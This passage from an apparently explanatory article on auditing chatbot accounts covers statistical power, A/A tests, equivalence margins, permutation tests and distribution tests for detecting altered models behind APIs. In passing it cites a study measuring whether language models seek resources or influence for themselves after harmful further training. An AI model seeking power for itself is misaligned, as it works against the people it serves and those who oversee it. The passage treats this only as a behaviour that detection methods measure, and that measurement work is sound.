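Three accounts are also too few to find most experiments. If a provider is testing a change on 10% of accounts, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of three randomly chosen accounts has it. A researcher would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

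### How large a difference the check could miss

A result that isn't significant may mean the two accounts behave the same, or the test was too small to tell them apart. The power of a test is its probability of finding a difference of a given size. It depends on the number of answers and how much they vary.

Suppose two accounts are each right about 92% of the time and each gives n independent answers. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between their scores would vary by chance, is:

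SE = √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / n)

With 600 answers per account, the standard error is 0.0157, or about 1.6 points. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For the test to reach this threshold in 80% of attempts, the true gap must be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The smallest gap the test can reliably find is therefore 2.8 × 1.57, or about 4.4 points. The test would miss a true gap of three points about half the time.

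Even that is optimistic, because the 600 answers came from only 200 questions. A question that is hard for ChatGPT on the first run will probably be hard on the second and third. If the repeated runs added no information, n would be 200 and the smallest reliably detectable gap would rise to 7.6 points. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. The true figure for this kind of test lies between 4.4 and 7.6 points.

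The researchers could have measured the gap between accounts more precisely by pairing the answers they already had. All three accounts answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them question by question. This cancels out the difficulty of each question and leaves only the variation between answers to the same question. In the audit's main runs, when GPT 5.3 Instant answered the same bias question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 5.5% of the time. With one answer per question from each account, the standard error of the gap is therefore √(0.055 / 200), or 1.7 points. Averaging three answers per question divides the variance by three, which reduces the standard error to just under one point.

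| Analysis of two accounts | Smallest gap found with 80% power |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, 600 independent answers each | 4.4 points |
| Unpaired, repeated runs add nothing (200 answers each) | 7.6 points |
| Paired by question, one run each | 4.6 points |
| Paired by question, three runs each | 2.7 points |

Given the last figure, the 3.2-point gap between the first two ChatGPT accounts is about 3.3 standard errors in a paired comparison. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, even allowing for the fact that it is the largest of three. The standard deviation of the three accounts' scores shows the same thing. Run-to-run variation alone should give about 0.7 points for ChatGPT, but the audit found 1.8. For the Claude and Gemini accounts, the same calculation predicts 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the audit found 0.3 to 0.6.

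So the ChatGPT accounts may well have differed. This estimate uses the agreement rate from the main runs and assumes that answers within a run are otherwise independent, which would be false if a problem lowered scores throughout one run. A proper paired test needs the individual answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends reporting question-level differences with their standard errors when comparing models, and the same advice suits accounts.

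If a fault appears in about half of the answers and a home tester sends 20 prompts from each account, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 44 percentage points or more. A test this small can confirm that a fault appears nearly always on one account and almost never on the other, but it can't show that the accounts are otherwise the same.

### A/A tests

An A/A test compares accounts that are meant to be identical to measure how much they still differ. The name comes from A/B testing, but in an A/A test both arms get the same version. Since the true difference should be zero, any gap comes from chance or from something the tester failed to match.

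Hannák and colleagues used duplicate accounts for this purpose in their study of search engines. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar check by Guha and colleagues, who studied Google's advertisements by posing as one invented person twice and as a second person once.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same check to language models. He wanted to find out whether further training had changed how two small open models behaved, for instance whether they still refused harmful requests. Before comparing versions, he had each of 40 set-ups answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about whether the model seeks resources or influence for itself, the two sets typically differed by about three points. The 95% confidence intervals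 excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Ten such cases would have shown that his error estimates were too small.

An A/A test still works when the person or program grading the answers is biased. A grader who is too harsh will be equally harsh on both sets of answers, so the expected difference is still zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), whose method Kaplan adapted, makes this point. It reports a difference of −0.05 between two samples from one model over 220 prompts, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

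A tester can run two kinds of A/A test on a chatbot. Sending the same prompts twice from one account, with memory off, measures sampling variation. Sending them from two accounts with matching settings measures sampling variation plus any hidden difference in how the provider treats the accounts. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 12% and 14% of answers in two batches from one account, but in 13% and 35% of answers in batches from two matched accounts. If the batches are large enough, something other than sampling variation is causing the larger gap.

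The tester should alternate batches between the two accounts instead of finishing one account before starting the other. Kaplan found that the scores of an unmodified model he controlled varied by up to about three points between rented servers. A gap like the one between the ChatGPT accounts could therefore come from differences between the servers that answered that day.

Repeating the A/A test on other days helps distinguish a passing problem from one attached to an account. If three accounts are served alike, a particular account has a one in three chance of coming last in each round, and a 1 in 27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last in all three further rounds. If the second ChatGPT account had kept coming last, an experiment arm or a flag would have become a more likely explanation than a bad server.

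### Showing that two accounts are close enough

An equivalence test can show that any difference between two accounts is probably too small to matter, though no test can show that they are exactly the same. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still be harmless. After collecting the answers, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and can call the accounts equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method tests each side of the margin separately at the 5% level.

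The intervals here assume, generously, that all the audit's answers are independent. The widest gap between the Claude Haiku accounts was 1.2 points, with an interval from about −2.3 to 4.7. That interval lies just within a margin of five points either way, so the two accounts were equivalent by that standard, but they would have failed with a margin of three points. The interval for the first two ChatGPT accounts runs from about 0.7 to 5.7 points, so they fail even with the five-point margin. A reader who saw only the p-values might have concluded that both pairs had passed the same test.

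The tester must choose the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin will fit any data. Kaplan acknowledges that he chose neither of his reference margins before measuring. For each 90% interval, he also reports the smallest range around zero that contains it, so readers can apply their own standard.

The right margin depends on the fault. If a chatbot gives the wrong answer in 80% of one user's chats and 10% of another's, a hidden difference of five points between the accounts can't explain much of the gap, and a margin of ten points is small enough. If the fault is a slight drop in accuracy, the margin has to be much smaller and the test much larger. For two accounts that are truly alike and right 92% of the time, an unpaired test with 80% power needs about 500 independent answers from each account for a margin of five points, and about 3,150 for a margin of two. If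 both accounts answer the same questions once each and the answers are compared in pairs, the test needs only about 190 and 1,180 questions, at ChatGPT's agreement rate.

A finding that two accounts are equivalent also applies only to the prompts tested. Kaplan found that harmful training had changed specific behaviors in his models, such as how often they sought resources for themselves, and that these changes did not show up in an overall score across seven areas. Two accounts could answer questions about social bias equally well but handle medical questions or long documents differently. The tester should therefore include prompts closely related to the original fault.

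Settings matter in the same way. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. The model behaved like one trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but gave the preferred answer 30 points less often when it was off. Two accounts that seem equivalent at ChatGPT's High thinking level could therefore differ at Instant.

### Why more prompts can't replace more accounts

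Showing that two accounts differ is easier than showing why. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 prompts from one free account and one Plus account and finds a four-point gap. The gap is certainly real for those two accounts. But the provider may have put them in different experiment arms, or one may have a safety flag. Either difference could affect all 10,000 answers, so the test can't show that the subscription caused the gap.

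When a provider assigns a treatment by account, as it does with hashed experiment groups, the account is the unit of analysis. In a comparison of plans, all the prompts sent from one account therefore count as one independent unit. Kaplan treated questions the same way. He used six versions of each main question but counted them as one unit, because a model that misjudges one version tends to misjudge the others.

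The effect on the standard error is easy to calculate. Let σ_a be the standard deviation of the accounts' true scores, σ_w the standard deviation of a single answer, k the number of accounts in each group and n the number of answers from each account. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

SE = √(2 × (σ_a² / k + σ_w² / (k × n)))

If accounts on the same plan are right 92% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between accounts, then comparing two accounts using 600 answers from each gives a difference with a standard error of 3.2 points. Even an unlimited number of prompts would reduce it only to 2.8, because more prompts don't reduce the variation between accounts. Using ten accounts in each group, with 60 answers from each account, reduces it to 1.8 with the same total number of answers.

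With only one account in each group, the tester can't estimate σ_a, because there is no second account in the same group to compare. Two accounts therefore can't show whether a plan, a country or any other fixed property of an account causes a difference. They can help when the tester can switch the suspected cause on and off within an account, as in the clear-and-copy test for memories. A tester can't do this with an experiment arm, and upgrading an account changes many things at once.

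### Permutation tests

With several accounts in each group, a tester can use a permutation test, which needs no assumptions about how the provider's system works. Suppose a firm opens eight new accounts, picks four at random to upgrade to a paid plan, and sends the same 100 questions from every account. The paid accounts get 91, 93, 94 and 95 right, an average of 93.25. The free ones get 87, 88, 89 and 92 right, an average of 89, so the gap is 4.25.

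If the plan made no difference, the eight scores would have been the same whichever four accounts the firm had upgraded. There are 70 ways to choose four accounts out of eight. The firm calculates the gap for each choice and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the real one. Only two are, the one from the actual grouping and the one from swapping the paid account that scored 91 with the free one that scored 92. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, provided the firm had decided beforehand to test whether paid accounts do better. If it had been testing for a difference in either direction, it would also have to count equally large gaps in favor of free accounts, and the p-value would be about 0.06.

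The number of accounts sets a limit on how strong the evidence can be, however many prompts each one sends.

| Accounts in each group | Possible groupings | Smallest possible p-value, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With one account in each group, even a perfect separation has a p-value of 0.5, meaning chance alone would produce it half the time. A tester who wants to allow for one result that doesn't fit the pattern needs, in practice, at least four accounts in each group.

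The test supports a causal claim only if the tester assigns the accounts at random. Tschantz and colleagues prove that determining whether a website uses a piece of information is a problem of causal inference, and they recommend randomized experiments because outsiders know little about the system. If the firm had compared four existing free accounts with four existing paid ones, the paying users might also have had older accounts or lived in different countries. Random assignment distributes such differences between the groups by chance, and the permutation test measures how large a difference chance alone could produce.

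*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes a similar design for Google's advertisements, with eight simulated users and two treatments. It warns against comparing a simulated user on Firefox with one on Internet Explorer, since Google can detect the browser. The accounts in a group also have to be separate units. If the provider assigns experiments by workspace, eight accounts in two workspaces count as only two units.

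Testing many things at once makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 20 kinds of prompt with a threshold of 0.05 for each, and the checks are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to show a difference when none exists. The *evalci* library adjusts the p-values for every comparison it runs, including those the user might not have reported. A tester without such software can divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which is simple but stricter than necessary.

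### Comparing the text of the answers

Scoring answers as right or wrong discards most of what they contain. Two accounts could both be 92% accurate even if one gives short, plain answers and the other gives long ones with lists. Researchers have developed tests that compare the whole distribution of text from two sources, meaning which answers each tends to give and how often.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether companies that offer Meta's open Llama models through an API serve the models Meta published. Without telling customers, a company might store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, or add a hidden watermark to its output. The researchers collected answers to the same prompts from the company and from the published model, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source.

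Their test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages:

distance = (similarity within A) + (similarity within B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two answers from A match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from B. If an answer from A and an answer from B also match at 20 on average, the distance is zero. If they match at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To find out whether chance could produce such a distance, the tester can run a permutation test, shuffling the answers between A and B many times and recalculating the distance each time.

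With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against less precise and watermarked versions of several models. It had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When a model had been trained further on a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When the researchers compared text character by character, as they had to for models that use different tokens, the test had less power but still detected every swap between unrelated models.

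Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from the published model as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services all passed. According to the paper, the company didn't see the results before publication.

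Later methods are more sensitive but need access that chatbot users don't have. According to *DiFR* (2025), the Rank-based Uniformity Test takes one answer per prompt from a service and compares it with about 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. It also needs the copy's score for each token. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run a copy of those companies' closed chatbot models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that uses the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and can detect a single step of further training. Only 23% of the services its researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned those probabilities, and the ordinary chat apps don't display them.

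*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make regular checks cheap for an ordinary user who sees only the model's text output. Its method looks for a change in one API over time, so a tester would have to adapt it to compare two accounts on the same day.

Gao and colleagues' test is easier to adapt because it needs only answers from both accounts. A tester would send the same 25 prompts ten times from each account, using a new chat each time, and could cut the answers to the same length before comparing them. At the audit's cautious rate of 150 prompts every three hours, the 250 chats per account would take two sessions. A long series could use up an allowance or trigger a safety check on one account, so the tester should record the order and times of the prompts.

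In a chat app, this test could easily be too sensitive. The answers may mention the user's city or the date, and a single extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it, so later positions no longer match. To see how the method behaves when there is no real difference, the tester can run an A/A test, which splits one account's answers into two halves and checks that the distance between them is close to zero. Shuffling answers between two accounts tests only whether those two accounts differ. To test the effect of a plan, the tester has to shuffle whole accounts between the groups, as the firm did with its eight accounts.

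A detected difference may have no practical importance. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the measured distance between two services' outputs and the gap in their accuracy. Two accounts could give answers with clearly different wording and still be equally reliable about tax rules or deadlines.

The distance does not identify the cause either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists changes that a service may undergo, including further training, less precise numbers, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and a new system prompt. Any of them can alter the text. In ChatGPT, a different fallback model or a search tool that is on for only one account could do the same. For example, the second ChatGPT account in the Stanford check scored 90.7%, almost the same as GPT 5.4 Thinking on that benchmark in the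 main runs (90.8%), so a router might have sent its questions to another model. But a different system prompt or one bad run could have produced the same score, and neither a larger sample nor a more sensitive test on the same answers would show which was the cause.
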